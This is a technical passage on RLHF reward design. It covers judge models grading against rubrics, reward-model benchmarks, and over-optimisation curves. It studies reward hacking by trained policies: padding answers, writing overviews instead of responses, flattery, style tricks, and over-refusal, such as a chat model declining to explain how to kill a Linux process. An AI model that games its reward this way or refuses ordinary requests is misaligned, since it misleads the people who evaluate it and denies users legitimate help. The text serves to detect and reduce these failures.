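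Lambert expects that millions of dollars' worth of such data never contributes to a final model. Many teams new to RLHF avoid the expense by using AI feedback or an existing reward model. A team that buys human labels should read the contract closely, since the default terms often forbid releasing the data.

### Matching the format to the purpose

| Purpose | Format | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
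| Ordering answers to one prompt | Plain choices, or rankings of a few answers | Several annotators on at least some pairs |
| Weighing gains on some prompts against losses on others | Stated strength or willingness to pay | A similar mix of prompts for every annotator |
| Rejecting answers below a fixed standard | Ratings | Example answers for each score |
| Finding mistakes in long answers | Marked passages | A short list of error types |
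| Producing corrected answers | Written critiques | A model that can revise from them |
| Detecting problems in a product | Thumbs up or down | A separate test for flattery |

For a general-purpose reward model, pairwise choices with a strength label are a sensible default. The label adds little work, and the team can ignore it in training if it turns out to be noise. It is probably also worth spending part of the budget on repeated judgements of the same pairs, since agreement improved the reward model more than stated strength did in Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment. A labelling tool can record response times without extra work, but no result on real model answers yet justifies using those times in training.

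## Scoring answers with written criteria and judge models

A judge model grades an answer against a rubric by giving a verdict on each written criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. This extends RL to requests whose answers no program can check, such as requests for medical advice, without anyone having to label new pairs of answers by hand. But the policy can exploit anything the criteria leave out and any flaws the judge misses.

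### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a user asks about a headache that won't go away. A rubric might give +3 for naming the warning signs that need urgent care, +2 for asking about current medication, and −1 for claiming to know the cause for certain. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

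where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. An answer that names the warning signs, doesn't ask about medication and makes no claim to certainty scores $(3 + 0 + 1)/6 = 0.67$.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) subtracts penalties instead and divides by the positive weights alone, so the same answer scores $3/5 = 0.6$. An empty answer scores 0.17 under the first formula, because it avoids the false claim, and 0 under the second. Both formulas rank the answers to one prompt in the same order, except that *Autorubric* raises negative totals to zero, so those answers tie. The choice of formula therefore matters little for GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt, but it matters if a team sets a fixed pass mark.

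*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward is a special case of this scheme, with a single criterion of weight 1 and a program that gives the verdict. Judge models need more compute than such a program. With eight rollouts and ten criteria, each prompt needs 80 verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues have the judge give all the verdicts on an answer in one call, while Rao and Callison-Burch make a separate call for each criterion so that a good impression on one does not affect the verdict on the next.

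### Where the criteria come from

Experts can write the criteria. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each of the 5,000 medical conversations in the HealthBench benchmark. This is slow, so most training sets use criteria written by a language model. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of generating checklists with a model. Checklists written from the instruction alone read more naturally. When the model was also given candidate answers, its checklists were more objective, and each item was more likely to cover a single requirement.

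A model can also work out criteria from preference pairs. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a model analyse the chosen and rejected answers and quote the passages behind each point. A teacher model then wrote a short rubric to explain the choice, and the researchers kept it only if a judge using it picked the chosen answer. Short rubrics seem to be enough. In an existing dataset where most rubrics had at least seven criteria, deleting a few at random changed accuracy by at most 0.42 points.

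In *Rubric-Arrow*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) train the rubric writer and the judge in turn. They first freeze the writer and reward the judge for scoring the chosen answer above the rejected one. They then freeze the judge and reward the writer for criteria that lead the judge to rank the pair correctly, subtracting a penalty for long or repetitive lists.

### Judges that reason before scoring

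A generative reward model gives its verdict in text, so unlike a scalar reward model, it can write out its reasoning about the answer first. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained their judge to write a justification based on the rubric before choosing an answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a judge of answers to questions about images. The judge wrote its reasoning freely, and a program rewarded it for valid formatting and for verdicts that matched those of several stronger models. Accuracy on individual criteria, measured by agreement with other models rather than with people, rose from 71.7% to 95.0%, but ordinary SFT had already reached 94.3%.

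Reasoning makes judging slower and does not guarantee accuracy. Jiang and colleagues timed reasoning reward models with 7 to 14 billion parameters at 170 to 382 seconds per 100 samples, compared with 28 seconds for their own 8-billion-parameter judge. Their judge also averaged 73.1 on ten preference tests, against 57.8 to 61.7 for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning models. Wang and colleagues had also found, in their HelpSteer2 experiment, that training a model to justify its choices lowered its accuracy.

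Yes-or-no verdicts also produce ties. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the two answers received the same score in 29% of pairs on one benchmark and 26% on another. They broke these ties by replacing each verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". This ranked 84% of pairs correctly on the first benchmark, whereas breaking ties at random would have ranked about 78% correctly. On the second, the gain over random tie-breaking was only about half a percentage point.

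### Comparisons with scalar reward models

The most useful comparisons are between versions of the same policy trained with different sources of reward. Jiang and colleagues collected results, some from earlier papers, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with DPO on preference pairs. Skywork is a scalar reward model trained on pairs.

| Source of the preference pairs | IFEval, strict | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
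|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| AI judge without checklists | 68.9 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Model-written checklists | 72.6 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| *Rubric-Arrow* | 75.6 | 54.3 | 45.7 |

The checklists come from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, whose results only partly support its title. The checklist-trained policy followed instructions better than the Skywork-trained one but scored lower on both tests of overall preference. A list of requirements probably captures what an instruction asks for better than what makes an answer pleasant to read. Checklists did help AI feedback, since training on the plain AI judge's labels lowered two of the three scores.

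*Rubric-Arrow*, whose criteria come from a model trained on preference pairs, beat Skywork on all three tests. With GRPO instead of DPO, the policy trained with Rubric-Arrow averaged 65.4 on IFEval and AlpacaEval, against 63.0 with Skywork and 56.1 for the untrained policy. However, the two reward models also differ in training data and base model, so the rubric may not explain the gap.

Liu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge, which uses criteria derived from pairs of answers, averaged 88.3% on three benchmarks, while the best scalar reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 81.4%. The scalar model was ahead on RewardBench, at 95.1% against 92.8%. Its lowest score was 44.8%, below chance, on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better answer is plainer in style than the worse one. The rubric-based judge scored 83.4% there. This suggests that explicit criteria help when style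 is misleading, but the judge also saw both answers together, while the scalar model scored each one separately, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap.

Writing down criteria does not help by itself. Jiang and colleagues also prompted two commercial models, one to write rubrics and the other to apply them. Accuracy was 71.3% when the judge compared two answers under the rubric and 42.1% when it scored each answer separately. Judging without a rubric gave 64.9%. Ties probably explain much of the low accuracy of separate scoring.

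### Weighting criteria by how informative they are

Many criteria don't distinguish better answers from worse ones in GRPO, because every rollout in a group passes or every rollout fails. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) found that 52% to 81% of criteria received the same verdict for all the rollouts in a group. The paper's method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows a technique that exam designers use to estimate a student's ability from questions of varying difficulty.

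Each criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. A small network predicts both from the text of the prompt and criterion, and training updates the network as new verdicts come in. An answer of quality $z$ passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}_j \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, given a prior that most answers are near average.

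Suppose three equally weighted criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and all have a discrimination of 1. One answer passes the two easier criteria, and another passes the two harder ones. Adding up points gives both answers 2 out of 3. With a standard normal prior, the model estimates quality at about 0.34 for the first answer and 0.25 for the second, because failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of a poor answer than failing a hard one.

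Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of medical, scientific and general prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The model earned 70.0% of the available rubric points before training, 73.8% after GRPO with ordinary weights, and 75.5% with the new method. The new method also beat the GRPO baseline by 1.7 points on the share of criteria met, but on that measure it was 0.2 points behind with Qwen3.5-2B and only 0.1 ahead with Llama 3.1 8B. With one training run per condition, the evidence for a general improvement is weak.

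Reducing the amount of judging looks more useful. The same model can select the criteria whose verdicts should be most informative about the current rollouts. Judging rollouts on only half of the criteria kept the score within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging and cut the time per training step by 24% to 29%.

This reward ignores the weights people assign to criteria, so a criterion about a dangerous drug dose counts no more than one about layout if both separate good answers from poor ones equally well. The method also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which is false when a rubric contains trade-offs, such as completeness against brevity.

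### How policies exploit the judge

Over-optimisation affects rubric rewards as well as scalar ones. Mahmoud and colleagues measured it in a May 2026 study by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts, using model-written rubrics. In each run, one judge model supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same criteria, for evaluation only. At regular checkpoints, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected.

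| Training judge | Prompts | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers understates the problem. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria before training, but 39% of the first criteria it newly credited during training were credited wrongly, because training reinforces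 answers that the judge scores too highly.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, such as a claim or a reason that it inferred from the context.
- In 29%, the answer mentioned a related idea or the right topic, but not the point the criterion required.

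The weaker judge produced about seven times as many wrong credits as the stronger one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and changed little during training. Splitting compound criteria into separate items should therefore help with any judge, although the study did not test this.

### Criteria that leave something out

Even a perfectly accurate judge would not solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the original model with answers from the medical run that used the stronger judge. Panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

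The rubrics encourage this because about 90% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while under 9% depends on correctness or on leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should include, but they can't list every way it might mislead or ramble. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, and slightly fewer of the criteria for correctness or omission. Its answers also grew longer and contained more false claims.

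These results are correlational, come from one training run per setting, and rely on judge models' ratings of overall quality. But judge models usually favour long answers, so bias is an unlikely explanation for their preference for the shorter originals.

In an extreme case from the early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, and the judge gave the overviews credit.

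### Biases that the judge brings

Judge models can also be sensitive to the order of the options, and they sometimes grade the same answer differently on different runs. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with known labels. The model graded too leniently on average, and it recognised 70% of the answers labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. A policy trained on such a judge's scores could pad its answers with almost no penalty.

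Changing the judge model can change a study's conclusion. In Rao and Callison-Burch's evaluation of three research assistants, the two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, disagreed on about one verdict in five. The gap between the top two systems was statistically significant when Claude judged but not when Gemini did.

Standard remedies do not help every judge. On the chatbot conversations, accuracy ranged from 60.4% for Gemini to 19.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the random shuffling of options lowered GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy by 4.3 points but raised Llama's by 4.6. Each setting was run only once, so some of these differences may be noise, but the choice of judge mattered far more than any adjustment to the better judges.

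They also ran a small RL experiment on 402 instruction-following prompts. The mean rubric score on validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 under the judge that had supplied the reward. When a different judge scored fresh answers, the gain shrank to 0.023 and was no longer significant.

### Remedies

A stronger judge is the simplest remedy, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs it roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine. Programs can replace the judge for some criteria. Yu and colleagues have a model extract a value from the answer, such as a time or an option letter, and a program then compares it with the correct value. The model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy it. In a test on 1,000 deliberately bad answers, the rate of undeserved credit was 18.0% with this method, 21.2% without the program, and 22.4% when the model was shown the correct values.

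The reward also drops to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion, so a policy can't make up for a wrong answer with good formatting. Across 15 visual benchmarks, the full method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. That comparison doesn't show how much each safeguard contributed.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) change the criteria during training. When they trained on a single criterion for fiction, performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then fell. Their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest. A frozen copy of the original model compares the rollouts in pairs, and each rollout's reward is the fraction of the other rollouts that it beats.

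When Qwen3-4B was trained with a fixed rubric and separate scores, its stories beat the original model's 57.5% of the time. Pairwise comparison alone raised this to 69.6%, while adding criteria gradually without pairwise comparison gave only 55.7%. The full method reached 73.9%. On HealthBench, by contrast, adding criteria gradually produced most of the gain. Health criteria are easier to check, so a judge can probably score them well without a second answer for comparison. Pairwise comparison also requires more judgments. With eight rollouts and 13 criteria, each prompt needs 364 comparisons, against 104 verdicts when answers are scored separately.

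*Open Rubric System* (2026) also argues for comparing answers directly, because giving each answer its own total score distinguishes poorly between good answers and is easier to game. *MatrixReward* (2026) compares rollouts criterion by criterion. It averages 63.0 on four benchmarks of open-ended writing and chat, 6.9 points above a baseline that scores each rollout separately.

When no remedy is available, stopping training early limits the damage. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely those answers became when they removed the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as with it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training reward kept rising almost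 to the end. The signal can show when a weak judge has stopped helping, but not what the rubric omits.

### Where the human judgement goes

Before rubrics were written for individual prompts, Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) had a model judge answers against a fixed list of principles. Recent results suggest that strong models can take over much of the work of applying criteria. The models in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders agree with one another.

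For a narrow, recurring task, training a classifier on human labels can still work better than prompting a judge model. On college chemistry answers, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human graders on 78.0% of verdicts, or 80.7% when given five graded examples. A much smaller classifier trained on human grades had reached 86.8%.

Choosing the criteria and weights is harder to delegate, because it means deciding what the policy should favour. If one answer names the warning signs and another asks about medication, weights of 3 and 2 on those criteria favour the first answer, and swapping the weights favours the second. Weights can record how much an improvement matters, which pairwise choices leave out. In the Pell Grant example, a team could give the grant information enough weight to override the majority's mild annoyance. But somebody has to choose that weight, and when a model writes the rubric,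 the weight is set without anyone noticing. The medical rubrics treated conciseness as nearly worthless, though nobody had chosen this, and the policy learned to do the same.

When criteria are derived from preference pairs, whoever labelled the pairs still decides what counts as a good answer. If the annotators favoured long answers, a filter that keeps only rubrics matching their choices may favour length too. A person can read a criterion that rewards length and delete it, which is impossible with a scalar reward model. The labels may also come from an AI model instead of a person. *CDRRM* and *Rubric-Arrow* both use the OpenRubrics collection, which draws partly on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback.

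Rubrics reduce the need for human preference data more in training than in evaluation, where people who compare whole answers without seeing the rubric can notice what it leaves out. Motwani and colleagues had three professional annotators compare 500 pairs of stories from the trained model and the original model, and the annotators preferred the trained model 70.5% of the time. This took far less labelling than the rankings for 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, but the annotators did not compare the trained model with one trained on a fixed rubric.

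## Testing a reward model before training against it

A reward model is trained to pick the better answer in a pair, but it is used to improve a policy. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) call this gap objective mismatch, a term from model-based reinforcement learning. There, an agent learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to choose actions, but more accurate predictions don't always lead to better actions. In RLHF, no single loss connects the reward model, the policy and the tests of the finished model, so gains in one may not carry over to the others. Lambert and Calandra criticise the common assumption that a policy is improving as long as its reward is rising. One of their examples is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process.

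A full training run is the real test of a reward model, but it makes sense to start with quicker tests. Each PPO run in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took two days on 16 GPUs, whereas scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the benchmark took about eight minutes.

### Held-out accuracy

The easiest test is to measure how often the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one in pairs kept out of its training data. Lambert and Calandra put the usual maximum at 60–75%. The test is good at catching outright failures. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size.

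A good result on held-out pairs is less informative, because the policy will soon be writing answers unlike those in the pairs. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and repeatedly tested the reward model on the policy's latest answers, using a stronger model's judgements in place of people's. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the reward model's accuracy fell towards 50%, which is no better than chance.

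### Benchmarks

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased requests from real chatbot users. In five domains, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model's scores should differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. Large score gaps between equally good answers would teach the policy to give only one of them.

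Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy, the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B, against 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. The table also shows a best-of-16 score, for which the reward model picks one of 16 answers from the policy.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
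| The same, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Calculated from the published results, the correlation between the benchmark score and the score after PPO is 0.72 across all 17 reward models. Without the three models trained on deliberately flipped labels, it is −0.72. The benchmark can therefore identify a broken reward model, but it didn't help in choosing among the other 14. The top-scoring reward model barely improved the policy, while one that scored 23 points lower raised the policy's score to 60.2.

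The top-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different branch of the model family, even though Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the checkpoint. They also reported the best checkpoint from each PPO setup, so their results would not show a decline later in training.

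Benchmarks look somewhat better when compared with human ratings of the trained models. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had nine reward models label answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained a copy of the model on each set of labels with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users. The reward models' accuracy on human preference pairs correlated at about 0.77 with the final ratings. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. Four of the nine trained models, including the one trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters), rated no higher than the model before DPO. Because DPO trained on a fixed set of answers, these policies had less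 opportunity to exploit the reward model than they would in online RL.

The benchmark also has to test what the policy is being trained to do. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used GRPO to train one policy against each of 17 reward models. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while scores on a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its test of personal preferences predicts best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks do.

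### Best-of-n selection

In a best-of-n test, the policy writes $n$ answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and a program or a person grades the highest-scoring answer. This tests the reward model on the policy's own answers without any training. Malik and colleagues ran the test with 113 reward models and found that the results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores, so for most models it gives much the same information as the benchmark.

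The best-of-16 score is not much better at predicting the result of RL. In the 17 PPO runs, its correlation with the score after PPO is 0.85, but this drops to −0.54 without the three reward models trained on flipped labels. The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among the Tülu policy's answers, yet were among the worst for training it.

One reason is that best-of-n stays close to the starting policy. Its KL divergence from that policy is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is only 1.8 for $n = 16$. In contrast, one of Ono and colleagues' RL runs reached its best true score at a divergence of about 100. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL divergence alone, since RL needs a much larger divergence for the same gain. Even so, a reward model that works well on answers the policy writes before training may fail on those it writes afterward.

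Plotting the graded score against $n$ is more useful. When Frick and colleagues did this with up to 32 answers, many reward models chose worse answers to coding problems as $n$ grew. With more candidates, a reward model is more likely to overrate a bad one, so a falling curve is an early warning.

### The right order but almost no gradient

Unlike best-of-n, RL is sensitive to the gaps between scores. Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt with 33% probability each and a fourth with 1% probability, and two reward models both rank the four answers correctly. The advantage is the score minus the policy's average score, so the same answer can still have a different advantage under each model.

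| Answer | Probability | Score, model 1 | Advantage, model 1 | Score, model 2 | Advantage, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 1.00 | +0.41 | 1.00 | +0.03 |
| B | 33% | 0.60 | +0.01 | 0.98 | +0.01 |
| C | 33% | 0.20 | −0.39 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| D | 1% | 0.00 | −0.59 | 0.00 | −0.97 |

Both models have 100% accuracy and the same range of scores, but nearly all of model 2's range separates one answer, which the policy hardly ever gives, from the rest. If the policy has one adjustable number (a logit) per answer, the gradient for each answer is its probability times its advantage. For answer A, that is 0.134 with model 1 and 0.010 with model 2. If model 1's scores are also the true quality of the answers, quality initially rises about 19 times as fast with model 1 as with model 2.

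In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) defined reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own answers. They proved that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. Because the theorem assumes exact gradients and tiny steps, they also ran experiments.

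The experiment used a strong reward model as the "true" reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each of six other reward models. Five were ordinary reward models trained on different data. The sixth was the true reward with the differences between its scores shrunk, which kept it perfectly accurate but gave it low variance. It improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, an ordinary reward model worked better than the true reward. The table shows how each property correlated with the gain in true reward after one epoch.

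| Property of the reward model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy averaged | 0.94 |

The experiment used only six reward models, one of them built to make this point, so the negative correlations do not mean that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, because training on an inaccurate reward eventually stops helping and can then make the policy worse. High variance is not enough either. In another experiment, training against the reward model with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and did not produce the best policy.

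The choice of algorithm can hide the problem. GRPO in its usual form divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Answer D would be absent from 92% of groups of eight, and in those groups the division would turn model 2's gaps of 0.02 into advantages as large as wider gaps would produce. But real reward models make errors, and the division would amplify scoring errors of 0.02 just as much.

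A team can measure reward variance without labels by sampling several answers to each training prompt and scoring them with each candidate reward model. It can then compare how widely each model's scores for the same prompt vary. The models' scores need to be on a common scale first, because doubling all the scores quadruples the variance.

### A short RL run

None of these tests would have prevented the failure that Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *R-Align*. They trained Qwen3-8B against two judge models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores were within a point of each other on three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests of coding, science, instruction following and general ability, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

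The judges' written reasons suggest why. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's reasoning matched it. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave the wrong reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In their example, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly prefers the comforting reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained against such a judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because a judge's stated reason may not be what drove its verdict.

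A team should always test candidate reward models with a short RL run that uses the real policy, prompts and algorithm. The run should include at least two candidates, and people should compare saved checkpoints with the starting model without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, so a fall from 60% to 50% would be easy to see. A judge model that played no part in the reward can check more checkpoints at lower cost.

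A very short run can still favour the wrong candidate, because a high-variance reward model may produce fast gains early but fail later. At least one run should therefore continue until the outside score stops rising.

### Over-optimisation curves

The classic measurements of over-optimisation come from Gao and colleagues. They let a 6-billion-parameter reward model play the part of the human annotators and call its scores the gold reward. Its labels trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and they then optimised policies against these proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

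$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. (This $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) In RL the gold reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the reward peaks at 3.1 at a KL divergence of about 106, and the gain is gone by about 786. If $\beta$ falls to 0.25, the peak moves to about 403 and the reward there rises to 5.0. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training.

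Larger proxy reward models and more preference data both raised gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In these runs, a KL penalty only limited the optimisation, much as stopping early would.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in RL also fits methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. Dropping the separate reward model therefore does not get rid of it.

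More recent work looks at which answers the reward model gets wrong, as well as how far the policy has moved. Ono and colleagues counted how often the reward model put an answer on the wrong side of its group's average. Such an error causes training to make a bad answer more likely or a good one less likely. These errors became more common as ordinary RL training went on. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, ordinary RL lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%.

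### Length, style and flattery

Longer answers are one of the easiest signs of over-optimisation to spot, though a hard question may need a long answer. Lambert and Calandra also list hedging, self-doubt, repeated phrases and needless refusals. A reward model may score these habits too highly because they often appeared in good answers in its training data.

Length is a poor substitute for quality, however. Frick and colleagues took pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer and tested a baseline that favours the longer one. It chose the correct answer 46% of the time, and only 31% on coding problems.

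Correcting for length does not stop over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but over-optimisation may have got worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference model, relied more on length. Length is probably the easiest shortcut to learn, and a policy that can't use it may learn another. The policies trained on rubrics also became long-winded, even with a strong judge.

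Flattery is harder to catch, and user trials missed it in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Steady human ratings therefore do not rule out over-optimisation, although falling ratings are strong evidence of it. A team can test for flattery by adding a mistaken opinion to a prompt and checking whether the reward model starts to score an answer that agrees with the opinion above one that doesn't. It can test for style bias in a similar way, by adding bullet points or padding to an answer without changing the content and checking whether the score rises.

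### Remedies

Researchers can train an ensemble of several reward models and lower the reward where the models disagree. Thomas Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that this reduces over-optimisation. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that it does not eliminate the problem, because the policy can still exploit any bias that all the models share. For example, if every model gives long answers higher scores, the models don't disagree, so the reward for long answers isn't lowered.

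Ono and colleagues compared several remedies, including an ensemble of three smaller reward models. The table shows win rates against human-written reference answers, as judged by a separate model.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary RL | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
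| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

On AlpacaFarm the ensemble mostly undid the damage from ordinary RL without improving on the starting model, and on summaries it did worse than ordinary RL. BSPO, which changes how the reward model is trained, was the best method in one column. SignCert-PO, Ono and colleagues' own method, leaves the reward model alone and gives less weight to answers whose advantage could easily change sign. It multiplies each advantage $A$ by

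$$1 - \frac{\epsilon\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert}{|A|},$$

where $h$ is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, $\bar h$ is the group's average, and $\epsilon$ sets the caution. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and a distance of 1, an advantage of 1 keeps 95% of its weight and an advantage of 0.1 keeps half. The method adds almost no training time and helped most when preference data was scarce. It still needs a KL penalty, since the true reward collapsed when the penalty was very small. The researchers also tuned every method on the judge's win rates, which a real team could only do by paying for many human comparisons.

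Lai and colleagues propose training judge models by rewarding a correct verdict only if the reason is also correct. On one benchmark, 29.2% of a 14-billion-parameter judge's correct verdicts had wrong reasons after this training, compared with 46.9% after training on verdicts alone. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, at 76.3% compared with 75.5%. They report that the new judges also trained better policies. The method depends on another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to supply the correct reasons.

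Another approach is to keep updating the reward model as the policy changes. SAVE, the method in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), does this without new labels. The reward model learns to predict its average score for each prompt, treats the policy's answers above that average as good and those below it as bad, and trains on the clearer cases. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and a policy trained with the improved reward model won 33.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, up from 30.2%. But the training signal comes from the reward model's own scores, so if it scores flattery above average, the update will make it reward flattery more.

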